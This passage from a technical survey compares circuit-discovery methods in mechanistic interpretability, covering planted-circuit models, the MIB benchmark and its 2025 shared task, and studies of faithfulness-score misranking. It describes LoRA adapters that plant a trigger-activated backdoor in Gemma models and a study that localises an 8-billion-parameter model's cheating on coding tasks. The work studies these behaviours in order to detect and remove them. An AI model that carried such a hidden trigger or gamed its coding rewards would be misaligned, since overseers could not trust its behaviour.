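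### How the whole set can fail when part of it passes

Keeping only the full planted set was sufficient in just 2 of the 11 models, but in all 11, some circuit made up entirely of planted latents passed both tests. After the first 10 to 30 planted latents, adding more made the backdoor less frequent. Masiak and colleagues conclude that the planted set includes latents that suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off.

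A toy adapter with three latents shows how this can happen. The two planted latents are P, which adds 3 to a total, and S, which subtracts 2. The third latent, C, is outside the planted set and adds 2. The backdoor appears if the total is above 2.

| Candidate circuit | Total with only the circuit kept | Total with the circuit ablated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and S (the planted set) | 1 | 2 | necessary but not sufficient |
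| P | 3 | 0 | passes both tests |
| P and C | 5 | −2 | passes both tests |

The intact total is 3, so the backdoor works. C normally offsets S, but when only the planted set is kept, S cancels most of P's contribution. The circuit of P and C passes both tests although half of it lies outside the planted set, so a circuit with low containment can still work.

Masiak and colleagues don't trace where the suppression comes from. The clean examples are one plausible source, because they also update the planted latents and train the model to give ordinary answers. Context distortion may contribute too, since ablating the rest of the adapter changes the inputs to later planted latents.

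The sufficiency test is also strict. With 1,000 prompts, a circuit would fail if it lost the backdoor on about four of them and gained it on none, so a planted set that fails may still produce the backdoor on most prompts.

### A known region compared with a list of edges

With an exact edge list, researchers can measure precision and recall and see which connections a method missed. A planted set includes no edges and no minimum list of latents. A method could find 20 of the 30 latents that matter, add 30 irrelevant planted ones, and still have perfect containment. Only the necessity and sufficiency tests could reveal the 10 missing latents, and redundancy might prevent even those tests from detecting them.

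In return, researchers don't have to choose the algorithm, as they do when they use SIIT to train a small network. With TopKLoRA, ordinary training determines the algorithm, inside a model that also has to answer thousands of unrelated instructions. The resulting circuits have the redundancy and suppression that researchers found in GPT-2's IOI circuit, which make agreement with any single list of components hard to interpret.

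Circuits are probably still easier to find in the planted models than in ordinary fine-tuned ones. For d = 8 and d = 4, the median circuit had 50 latents, compared with 200 without routing, so routing appears to concentrate the backdoor as well as fix its location.

The adapters that Masiak and colleagues have released don't all offer the same kind of reference. *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, from interpretable-finetuning, contains 15 backdoored Gemma adapters. They have no planted set, so users know only the trigger, the response and the layers with adapters, although the documentation presents the mechanism as known. Standard software also loads them as ordinary LoRA without reporting an error. This changes the model and may disable the backdoor.

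### Several known circuits in one model

Most planted-circuit models have only one task, so a method can do well by finding whatever affects the output. In a language model, the method also has to separate the components for one task from those for others. The TopKLoRA models test this to some extent, because the backdoor shares its adapters with instruction-following. However, only the backdoor has a known location.

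Anders and Garriga-Alonso had designed their shared-MLP models in 2024 as a stricter test, in which one small transformer contains several exactly known circuits. They designed circuits for four tasks:

- checking whether parentheses balance
- checking whether there are more opening than closing parentheses
- blanking out a token that repeats the one before it
- blanking out every token that has already appeared

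They then combined tasks in one model and trained it with SIIT. The first token of each input specifies the task, and a spare attention head reads it. Each circuit has its own heads.

Sharing a model between tasks complicates interchange interventions because the two inputs may come from different tasks. For example, replacing the task token could leave the parenthesis task with an input full of letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore replaced each invalid token with a random one from the task's vocabulary.

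They had hoped to use the models to test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's activations into interpretable features, but ran out of time. They also noted that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, either the autoencoder or the training that was supposed to create those features could be at fault.

They also suggested something closer to TopKLoRA, which was to fine-tune GPT-2 so that the known IOI circuit accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on the IOI task. This would give a pretrained model an exact reference circuit, but they didn't try it.

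### What the adapter design leaves untested

Masiak and colleagues planted only one backdoor, in one pretrained model and one range of layers. Its trigger is a literal tag and its response is a fixed phrase, so the circuit may be much simpler than one for a behaviour such as deception. Running their search also requires knowing the trigger. They ran only their own search on the planted models, so the results don't show how ACDC or EAP-IG would do on them.

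There is some evidence that routing can isolate more complicated behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, routed an 8-billion-parameter model's cheating on coding tasks into added MLP neurons. Removing those neurons cut the cheating rate from as much as 38% to nearly zero.

The planted set used as the reference also omits the pretrained model's frozen heads and MLPs, which carry information between adapters and turn the latents' outputs into text. A method that searches for edges between heads and MLPs therefore has no reference edges to match.

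Fine-tuning may make a behaviour unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic changes its activations even on unrelated text, enough to reveal the topic. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this effect. The 10,000 ordinary instructions in the TopKLoRA training data may also reduce it, but Masiak and colleagues didn't test for it.

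The largest gap concerns behaviours learned in pretraining. An adapter adds a behaviour to a finished model, and switching the adapter off removes it. GPT-2, by contrast, learned to solve IOI during pretraining, in weights that it also uses for other tasks.

Gradient routing can work during pretraining. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model from scratch on English and Spanish stories and routed the Spanish text to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled and therefore unrouted. After they removed the designated heads and neurons, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens. They did this to remove knowledge, and didn't test whether circuit discovery methods could find the designated heads and neurons.

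*Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead uses 35 models trained on natural language, in which only a fixed number of MLP neurons are active at a time. Researchers know the units these models compute with, but not which units a given task should use, because nobody planted a circuit in them.

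## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its 2025 shared task

The studies so far used different tasks, ablations and scores, so their results are hard to compare. *CircuitKIT* describes this as a general problem with published circuit work. Each code repository fixes its own ablation, and a different ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes these choices. It has two tracks. One tests methods that locate particular variables in a model's activations, such as the carried digit in an addition. The other tests circuit discovery methods, mainly by the faithfulness of their circuits, but also by overlap on one small model with a planted circuit.

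### Tasks, models and inputs

The circuit track has four tasks. It includes IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits because researchers had already studied them heavily, and adds MCQA and ARC because they were less studied. MCQA is a multiple-choice task in which the prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only has to pick the right letter. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, has grade-school multiple-choice science questions, split into an easy set and a harder one.

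The four pretrained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the task's questions correctly. The published results cover 11 such pairs, counting the two ARC sets separately. GPT-2 is tested only on IOI, and Llama-3.1 is tested on every task.

Each clean prompt comes with a fixed corrupted prompt that has a different correct answer. The metric m is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. MIB always tests circuits with resample ablation from the corrupted prompt, so the ablated part of the model pushes towards the corrupted prompt's answer. A circuit can therefore have a faithfulness above 0 without favoring the clean prompt's answer. For example, if m is 4 for the full model and −4 for the fully ablated one,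 a circuit that gives both answers the same logit has an m of 0 and a faithfulness of (0 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.5.

Researchers search for circuits on a training set and can check them on a public test set, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. For IOI, the private prompts contain names and objects that don't occur in the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,000 private prompts for IOI but only 50 for MCQA.

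To compare circuits made of edges with circuits made of whole components or individual neurons, MIB measures the size of every circuit in edges. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including a quarter of its neurons counts as including a quarter of each of those edges.

### Why MIB has two faithfulness scores

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had meant two different things by a good circuit. Some wanted the part of the model that performs the task well. Others wanted the smallest part that behaves as the model does, including its mistakes. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 is excellent by the first standard and flawed by the second, because it has probably left out components that lower the model's performance. MIB therefore reports two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

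CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where C_k is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's edges and f is its faithfulness. These are the two areas that Tan and colleagues measured on the InterpBench models. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0.

Suppose a method's circuits have the following faithfulness:

| Proportion of edges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
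|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends. For CPR, this gives 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.15, or 1.06. For CMD, it gives 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.21.

If the circuit with half the edges had matched the model exactly, with a faithfulness of 1 instead of 1.3, CPR would have fallen to about 0.93 and CMD to about 0.08. A circuit that overshoots the model therefore gets a better CPR but a worse CMD than one that matches it.

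### How much each circuit size counts

MIB evaluates nine circuits per task, with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. The full model is the last point on the curve. These sizes are packed closely together at the small end, but the area is measured on an ordinary linear scale. With the trapezoidal rule, the sizes have these weights:

| Share of edges | 2% or less | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
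|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the score | 3.5% | 4% | 7.5% | 20% | 40% | 25% |

The circuit with half the model's edges therefore counts more than ten times as much as the five smallest circuits combined. In GPT-2 small, the largest of those five has about 650 edges (2%), while the annotated IOI circuit has 1,041. Circuits clearly smaller than the annotated one thus have almost no influence on the score.

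A method could fail completely at 2% and below, match the model from 5% upwards, and still have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as most of the leading results on the benchmark. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25. Random rankings come close, with CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the linear scale can even make CMD favour a curve that overshoots, which CMD is supposed to penalise. The paper compares two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises early and one that rises late and then overshoots. Both CMD and CPR rank the late curve higher. The paper's alternative, the circuit recognition score, measures the area on a logarithmic scale of size, which gives small circuits more weight, and it ranks the early curve higher.

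For any one series of circuits, CMD must be at least the difference between CPR and 1, because the average distance from 1 is at least the distance of the average from 1. But in MIB's results, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI in Gemma-2. If both scores came from the same circuits, the CMD would be at least 2.20.

The two scores must therefore describe different circuits, so a method with the best CPR and a low CMD hasn't necessarily found one circuit with both properties. The circuits probably differ because edges are ranked by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. In a signed ranking, the edges that lower performance come last, so its circuits overshoot the full model's performance. An absolute ranking includes those edges early if their effects are large.

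### The methods that MIB compares

Most of the methods in MIB's first results are based on activation patching. They include exact edge activation patching, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-inputs blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings, as in Hanna and colleagues' method, while EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model. Node attribution patching, with or without integrated gradients, scores whole components.

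MIB also tests EAP with different ablations. Besides resampling and mean ablation, it uses optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant chosen to reduce task performance as little as possible. This is meant to remove the information the component carries without feeding later components a value that disrupts them. Unlike a mean, the constant has to be found by optimisation.

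UGS (uniform gradient sampling) learns a mask over the edges by learning the probability that each one belongs in the circuit. While an edge is still uncertain, training blends its original and ablated activations in random proportions and uses the gradients at these blends to raise or lower the probability.

The information flow routes method, which Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita introduced in 2024, needs neither a corrupted input nor gradients. It scores an edge by how much of the receiving component's input comes from the sending component. For example, suppose a component's input is the vector (4, 0), the sum of (3, 0) from one component and (1, 0) from another. The first edge scores 0.75 and the second 0.25. The scores of all edges into a component add up to 1.

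In MIB's results, attribution and mask learning worked best. Circuits made of edges were generally better than circuits made of whole components, and integrated gradients usually helped. UGS also did well, but no method was best everywhere. For Llama-3.1 on the harder ARC questions, plain EAP did better than both versions that use integrated gradients. Its CMD was 0.18, compared with 0.22 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.37 for EAP-IG-activations.

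### AUROC beside CMD

Mueller and colleagues included a model with a planted circuit because completeness can't be computed without knowing which components a circuit should contain. They also note that faithfulness has no clear upper or lower bound, so it is hard to tell how far a method is from the best possible result. The model is the small IOI transformer from InterpBench, trained with SIIT, and MIB scores methods on it by AUROC over edges.

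The table sets these AUROCs beside the CMDs for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Ablation used in the search | AUROC, planted model | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge activation patching | resample | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | resample | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP | mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP | optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | resample | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-activations | resample | 0.81 | 0.03 |
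| Information flow routes | none | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | none | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching has the most striking result, with the best CMD but an AUROC of 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. An AUROC this low means that the method tends to rank reference edges below the others, and reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72.

That is almost the same as the 0.73 for EAP, which approximates the effects that exact patching measures. A problem with the sign of the scores on the planted model would explain this more simply than a real failure to find the circuit. For instance, many reference edges might have large negative effects in that model, so a signed ranking would put them at the bottom. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason not to rely much on this row.

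The three versions of EAP are more informative because they differ only in the ablation. Switching from resampling to means raises AUROC slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78, but makes CMD about ten times worse. CMD gets worse because MIB tests all circuits by resampling, while a search with means selects edges by their importance under a different ablation. The same kind of mismatch had made ACDC look bad on Tracr models, where it lowered overlap instead.

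The planted model may be less sensitive to this choice than GPT-2. In the main InterpBench models, mean and resample ablation separated the circuit from the rest about equally well, because SIIT, which GPT-2 has not undergone, had trained the components outside the circuit to have almost no effect. If the same is true of the IOI model, searching with mean ablation loses little there.

Information flow routes matches EAP-IG-inputs on AUROC, at 0.71, but has a far worse CMD. Its scores depend on the size of each contribution, not on whether it matters to the task. In GPT-2, a component may add a large vector that is nearly the same for the clean and corrupted prompts. Information flow routes would rank that component's edges highly, although resampling them would change little. A small model trained for a single task probably has fewer such components.

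Mueller and colleagues tested ten methods apart from the random ranking. The other three are UGS and the two node-based versions of attribution patching. Across all ten, the rank correlation between AUROC and CMD is near zero, where 1 would mean that both scores put the methods in the same order. Without exact patching, the correlation is about 0.35. Mueller and colleagues do not report these correlations, which are new calculations from the published figures.

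These data don't show that overlap and faithfulness are unrelated. With ten methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a moderate positive one. Several methods also have CMDs of 0.02 or 0.03, and their order within that group means little, particularly since a CMD that low doesn't depend much on the smallest circuits.

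The two columns also come from different models. A method may find the right edges in a small model with a planted circuit and the wrong ones in GPT-2, in which case overlap and faithfulness could still agree within each model. It is fairer to compute both metrics on the same models. Tan and colleagues did this with 16 InterpBench transformers and also found that the two metrics ranked the methods differently, which is better evidence of a real disagreement than MIB's table.

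Exact patching was also at a disadvantage because it requires so many runs that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it than for the other methods. Fewer examples make the scores noisier, but noise alone should move AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition based on MIB in 2025. Teams had from May to August to submit circuits, or a score for every edge, which the organisers tested on the private prompts. According to BlackboxNLP's rules page, *Shared Task* (2025), the circuit track used two criteria, CPR and CMD. Three teams submitted eight methods.

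Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, reasoning that each might be biased towards different parts of the model. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. They also tried taking the highest score, which resembles a union of the circuits, and the lowest, which resembles an intersection, but the average worked best.

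Their sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores to initialize edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask over the edges. The mask doesn't show whether an edge helps or hurts, so they recover the sign from either the original EAP-IG scores or gradients. The hybrid ensemble averages the result with the scores from the other three methods.

Yaniv Nikankin and his co-authors kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how edges are selected. They recalculated the scores on random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores didn't have a stable sign. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. They also replaced the usual greedy construction with integer linear programming, which searches for the best set of edges as a whole.

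The third team, Nicolò Brunello and others, scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges. This worked for IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, but less well for the same task in Qwen-2.5, where the CMD was 0.57 and the CPR was 0.35.

Arad and colleagues single out the Nikankin team's submission for its CMD scores and the hybrid ensemble for its CPR scores. They conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the metric. They suggest that dropping unstable edges makes a circuit behave more like the whole model, because it removes edges with strong but inconsistent effects.

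The gains in CMD look doubtful, however, when the baseline is measured on the same prompts. Arad and colleagues' results list a CMD of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 for EAP-IG-inputs on the three model–task pairs that every team had to attempt. They label these as scores on the private test set, but the figures are identical to the public-test scores that Mondorf and colleagues copied from the original MIB paper. Mondorf and colleagues also give private-test scores for this baseline, and these are lower:

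| Method | CMD: GPT-2 IOI | CMD: Qwen IOI | CMD: Qwen MCQA | CPR: GPT-2 IOI | CPR: Qwen IOI | CPR: Qwen MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
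| Nikankin and co-authors | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Of the submissions in the table, only the hybrid ensemble improved on the baseline's CMD on these three pairs, by 0.01 on a task with 50 test questions. Mondorf and colleagues describe its average CMD of 0.03 as the lowest on the leaderboard, but the baseline's average also rounds to 0.03. The Nikankin team's submission tied with the baseline on IOI and was worse on MCQA. It did well on some of the larger models, with a CMD of 0.03 for Gemma-2 on the easy ARC questions, for example, but its CMD for Llama-3.1 on MCQA was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

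The improvement in CPR is much clearer. The hybrid ensemble averaged 1.83, compared with 1.59 for the baseline. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Mondorf and colleagues chose the edge pruning settings by minimising CMD minus CPR on the validation prompts. Tuning to the benchmark's own scores is legitimate in a competition, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the method finds better circuits by other standards.

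The planted model could have provided one such standard. But the AUROC column in the published table is blank for every submission, so the shared task measured progress by faithfulness alone. This matters most for CPR. A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits outperform the full model by a wide margin, probably because they leave out components that a complete circuit would include. The hybrid ensemble's circuits may therefore have become less complete as its CPR rose, but nobody has published the overlap scores that would help settle this.

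### MIB since the competition

Arad and colleagues kept the leaderboard open after the competition, but the workshop's next edition didn't repeat the shared task in the same form. Its call for papers (BlackboxNLP, 2026) doesn't mention MIB. It announces a special track for reproducing established interpretability results and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new models and datasets.

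Researchers have continued to use MIB, though often only part of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates RelP, an attribution method that computes gradients through a simplified replacement of the model, on Llama-3.1. It reports only CMD, where RelP ranked first on three of the five tasks and second on the other two. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instead uses InterpBench's known circuits to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does, because MIB and similar benchmarks test only whether a method locates the components.

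Vaidyanathan and colleagues have gone furthest in adding to MIB's scores. They focus on backup components, which make even exact patching misleading. When they patched GPT-2's IOI heads in the usual way, the backup heads appeared more important, with an effect of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the heads that normally copy the name. When they also held some later components at their clean values to prevent them from compensating, the order reversed, with effects of 0.60 for the backup heads and 1.16 for the normal heads.

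Their discovery method, JuntaLearner, applies this idea to sets of components. It starts with large sets, learns which ones do the most damage when patched together, and gradually shrinks them. It then ranks the components using the gradients recorded along the way.

They grade circuits by two measures besides faithfulness. "Kill" is the share of performance lost when the circuit is patched, where 1 means as much damage as patching every candidate component. "Net" is "Kill" minus the average damage that patching the same circuit does to other tasks, which penalises circuits full of components the model needs for many tasks. A highly faithful circuit can score badly on both, because the rest of the model may be able to replace it or because it isn't specific to the task.

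On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the released circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method, on CMD, kill and net. The JuntaLearner paper doesn't report a win on CPR, which it criticises for rewarding overshoot. All four measures test behaviour. Kill and net address necessity and specificity, which faithfulness doesn't measure, but neither requires a reference circuit, so neither can show whether a method has found every component of a known circuit.

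## Edited reference circuits and the errors of faithfulness scores

When a discovered circuit gets a good faithfulness score, either the method found a good circuit or the score is unreliable. In 2026, Geng and colleagues tested the score without using a discovery method. They took reference circuits, swapped some of their edges for others, and checked whether the circuits with better scores also reproduced the model's answers better. They call it misranking when the worse of two equally large circuits gets the higher score.

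### Making circuits of equal size

The study covers 14 tasks. Four have annotated references: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym. In Acronym, eight attention heads of GPT-2 small predict the letters of an acronym. The other ten tasks, identified by number, use InterpBench transformers, each trained to contain a known circuit.

Converting InterpBench's node-based references to edges by keeping every outgoing edge of each node increased task 113 from 30 listed edges to 587. The converted circuits gave the same answers as the node versions under all three types of ablation. They reliably copy the planted nodes, but they are not minimal lists of edges, since many of the added edges may do nothing. Keeping connections that the listed graph leaves out also makes the conversion much like the source-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the weaker test.

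To make a candidate, the researchers removed k components of the reference at random and added k from outside it. The edits ranged from a single component to 75% of the reference, with about 30 candidates for each size of edit. Each circuit then received two measurements:

- **Faithfulness:** the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts, with resample, mean or zero ablation.
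- **Agreement:** how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including its mistakes, on 100 other prompts. This always uses resample ablation, with replacement activations from three other prompts in turn. For Greater-Than, it is instead the share of answers that are later than the starting year.

A pair is misranked if the circuit with lower agreement has higher faithfulness. Ties count as not misranked.

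### Agreement falls as edges are replaced

Agreement was between 97.33% and 100% for the unedited InterpBench references and generally fell as the edits grew. The table gives the average agreement in percent and the IoU between the edited circuit and the reference. This IoU depends only on the share replaced.

| Share of reference replaced | None | One edge | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
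| IoU with the reference | 1 | above 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| IOI | 99.0 | 99.0 | 94.7 | 87.0 | 66.2 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 99.3 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| InterpBench 113 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 91.0 | 58.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| InterpBench 93 | 99.9 | 92.9 | 85.7 | 65.5 | 46.5 | 15.2 | 10.8 |
| InterpBench 111 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

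On average, therefore, overlap and behavioural agreement decline together. On task 113, agreement drops to about 3%, roughly the rate from guessing among 30 answers. Swapping a single edge on task 93 lowers agreement by 7 points on average, although the edited circuit still has an IoU of 0.98 with the reference. Some edges must matter far more than others, as the missing edge to MLP 0 did for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2.

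Task 111 is an exception, because its circuits still agree with the model on 90% of answers after three quarters of the reference is removed. Perhaps only a few of the reference's edges matter, or the model gives the same answer so often that a broken circuit can match it by default. In either case, agreement is weak evidence about the planted mechanism on this task.

These edits are random, and a random replacement edge is unlikely to serve the same function as the original. Discovery methods are designed to find edges that preserve the model's output, so their circuits could overlap just as little with the reference circuit and still match that output.

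### How often the worse circuit scores higher

With resample ablation, Geng and colleagues found misranked pairs among the edited circuits on all 14 tasks. The share of misranked pairs ranged from 4.4% to 7.8% on the annotated tasks and from 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. The losses were usually small, with a median difference in agreement of 1 percentage point on the annotated tasks and about half a point on InterpBench.

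On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts with three replacements each give 300 answers, so a 1-point difference is three answers. The study counts any difference beyond rounding error as misranking. With another 100 prompts, some of these differences would probably disappear or change sign.

Larger differences are harder to attribute to chance. The next table gives the share of all pairs of edited circuits that were misranked, and the share in which the higher-scoring circuit's agreement was at least 5 points lower. These percentages are calculated from the published counts.

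| Ablation used for faithfulness | Annotated tasks, all | Annotated tasks, 5 points or more | InterpBench, all | InterpBench, 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 5.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

With resample ablation, serious misrankings make up less than 1% of pairs. That is still 333 pairs on the annotated tasks and 1,138 on InterpBench, though many involve the same circuits. With zero ablation, serious misrankings make up more than a fifth of all pairs. On Greater-Than, the overall misranking rate rises from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. In these misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit's agreement was 25.52 points lower on average.

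In the rows for mean and zero ablation, the score and agreement use different ablations, because agreement always uses resampling. A circuit may need different edges under a different ablation, as ACDC's results on Tracr models showed. Only the resample row shows whether a score misrepresents behaviour under the ablation it uses.

Zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. On IOI, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs that included the annotated reference, compared with 3.9% for zero ablation. Most of mean ablation's errors came from moderate edits. It misranked 25 of 30 pairs when 5% of the reference was replaced, but none when 50% was replaced. This adds to the evidence that the IOI circuit's score depends on the testing protocol.

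### When a damaged circuit beats the planted one

The most extreme failures involve the planted references. On task 93 with zero ablation, faithfulness scores misranked 71.7% of the pairs of the reference and an edited circuit, with an average difference in agreement of 61.29 points. All 30 circuits missing 75% of the reference scored higher than the reference, even though they agreed with the model on about 11% of answers, compared with 99.89% for the reference.

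These failures almost vanish with the other ablations. Across the ten InterpBench tasks, the results for pairs of a planted reference and an edited circuit were:

| Ablation used for faithfulness | Misranked, out of 1,769 | Median difference in agreement | Difference of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 50 | 0.11 points | 0 |
| Mean | 84 | 0.41 points | 1 |
| Zero | 539 | 7.15 points | 364 |

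With resample ablation, faithfulness never led to a serious error in choosing between a planted circuit and an edited one. InterpBench's training also uses resample ablation, so components outside the circuit can still contribute constants, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues found that in the 16 main models, most nodes outside the circuit with large effects under zero ablation had low variance, as expected if their contributions were nearly constant. Task 93's model isn't one of the 16, but the same explanation probably applies.

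KL divergence heavily penalizes confident errors, which may explain why a circuit that is nearly always wrong can score so much better than the reference. Suppose the model is almost certain of one answer out of 11. A broken circuit that spreads its probability evenly has a divergence of about ln 11, or 2.4. A reference that has lost a necessary constant may be confidently wrong instead. If it gives the model's answer a probability of one in a billion, its divergence is 20.7. Geng and colleagues don't test this explanation, but in a quarter of the 539 cases the divergences differed by more than 48, which would require extreme confidence of this kind.

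### Misranking among discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing on edges, 30 times each per task, and took circuits of the same size as the reference. They compared only circuits that came from the same method. With resample ablation, the misranking rates and the average differences in agreement were:

| Method | Annotated tasks | Difference | InterpBench | Difference |
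|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% | 0.32 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% | 0.11 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% | 0.12 points |

On the annotated tasks, the error rates of 13.2% to 24.4% are well above those for edited circuits. This doesn't show that discovery makes the score less reliable, because repeated runs of one method tend to find circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. The median difference was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. Of the 5,316 pairs on the annotated tasks, 36 were misranked with a difference of at least 5 points, as were 2 of the 15,089 pairs on InterpBench.

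Ties also contribute to EAP-IG's low rate on InterpBench. On several of these tasks, all its circuits agreed with the model on every answer, so there was no worse circuit to prefer.

Replacing KL divergence with a logit difference or a probability difference reduced the share of discovered pairs misranked on the annotated tasks only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.4% and 17.6%, respectively. However, both differences measure support for the correct answer, while agreement increases when a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. This mismatch may matter most on Docstring, where the model is often wrong. The probability difference misranked 53% of the edited pairs there, even with resampling.

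### Matching answers and matching probabilities

Misranking treats agreement as the standard and faithfulness as the thing that can be wrong. But the two measure different aspects of behaviour, and it isn't always clear which is the better guide. Suppose that on one IOI prompt the model slightly favours "Mary":

| | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" | Same answer as the model | KL divergence |
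|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.52 | 0.48 | | |
| Circuit A | 0.48 | 0.52 | no | 0.003 |
| Circuit B | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes | 0.47 |

Circuit A ranks worse by agreement, but it reproduces almost exactly the nearly equal weight the model gives the two names. A researcher studying how the model weighs the names would be right to prefer it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes near a decision boundary can flip an answer while larger changes elsewhere leave it the same, but they don't report how many misrankings this causes.

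*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such prompts matter. It measures agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On the harder ARC questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1's edges matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers chosen by margins similar to those of the errors, the circuit matched only 46.7%, so much of the original gap came from the model choosing its wrong answers by smaller margins.

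High agreement can also hide large differences on the model's errors. On IOI with mean ablation, the annotated circuit and three discovered ones reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. This gap remained after Zhang and colleagues matched the margins. GPT-2 makes errors on about 0.9% of their IOI prompts, so a circuit could reach 99% agreement while reproducing none of them, and a test on 100 prompts would include only about one error.

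The Docstring reference's low agreement, 34% in the edit experiments, also depends partly on the test. Zhang and colleagues found 47.2% agreement on correct answers and 38.9% on errors, or about 44% overall. Some of the difference may be because they kept whole heads rather than selected edges.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, the change ablation causes in the inputs to the remaining components. The replacement values can disrupt one circuit less than another, and the less disrupted circuit may score higher even if it reproduces the model less well.

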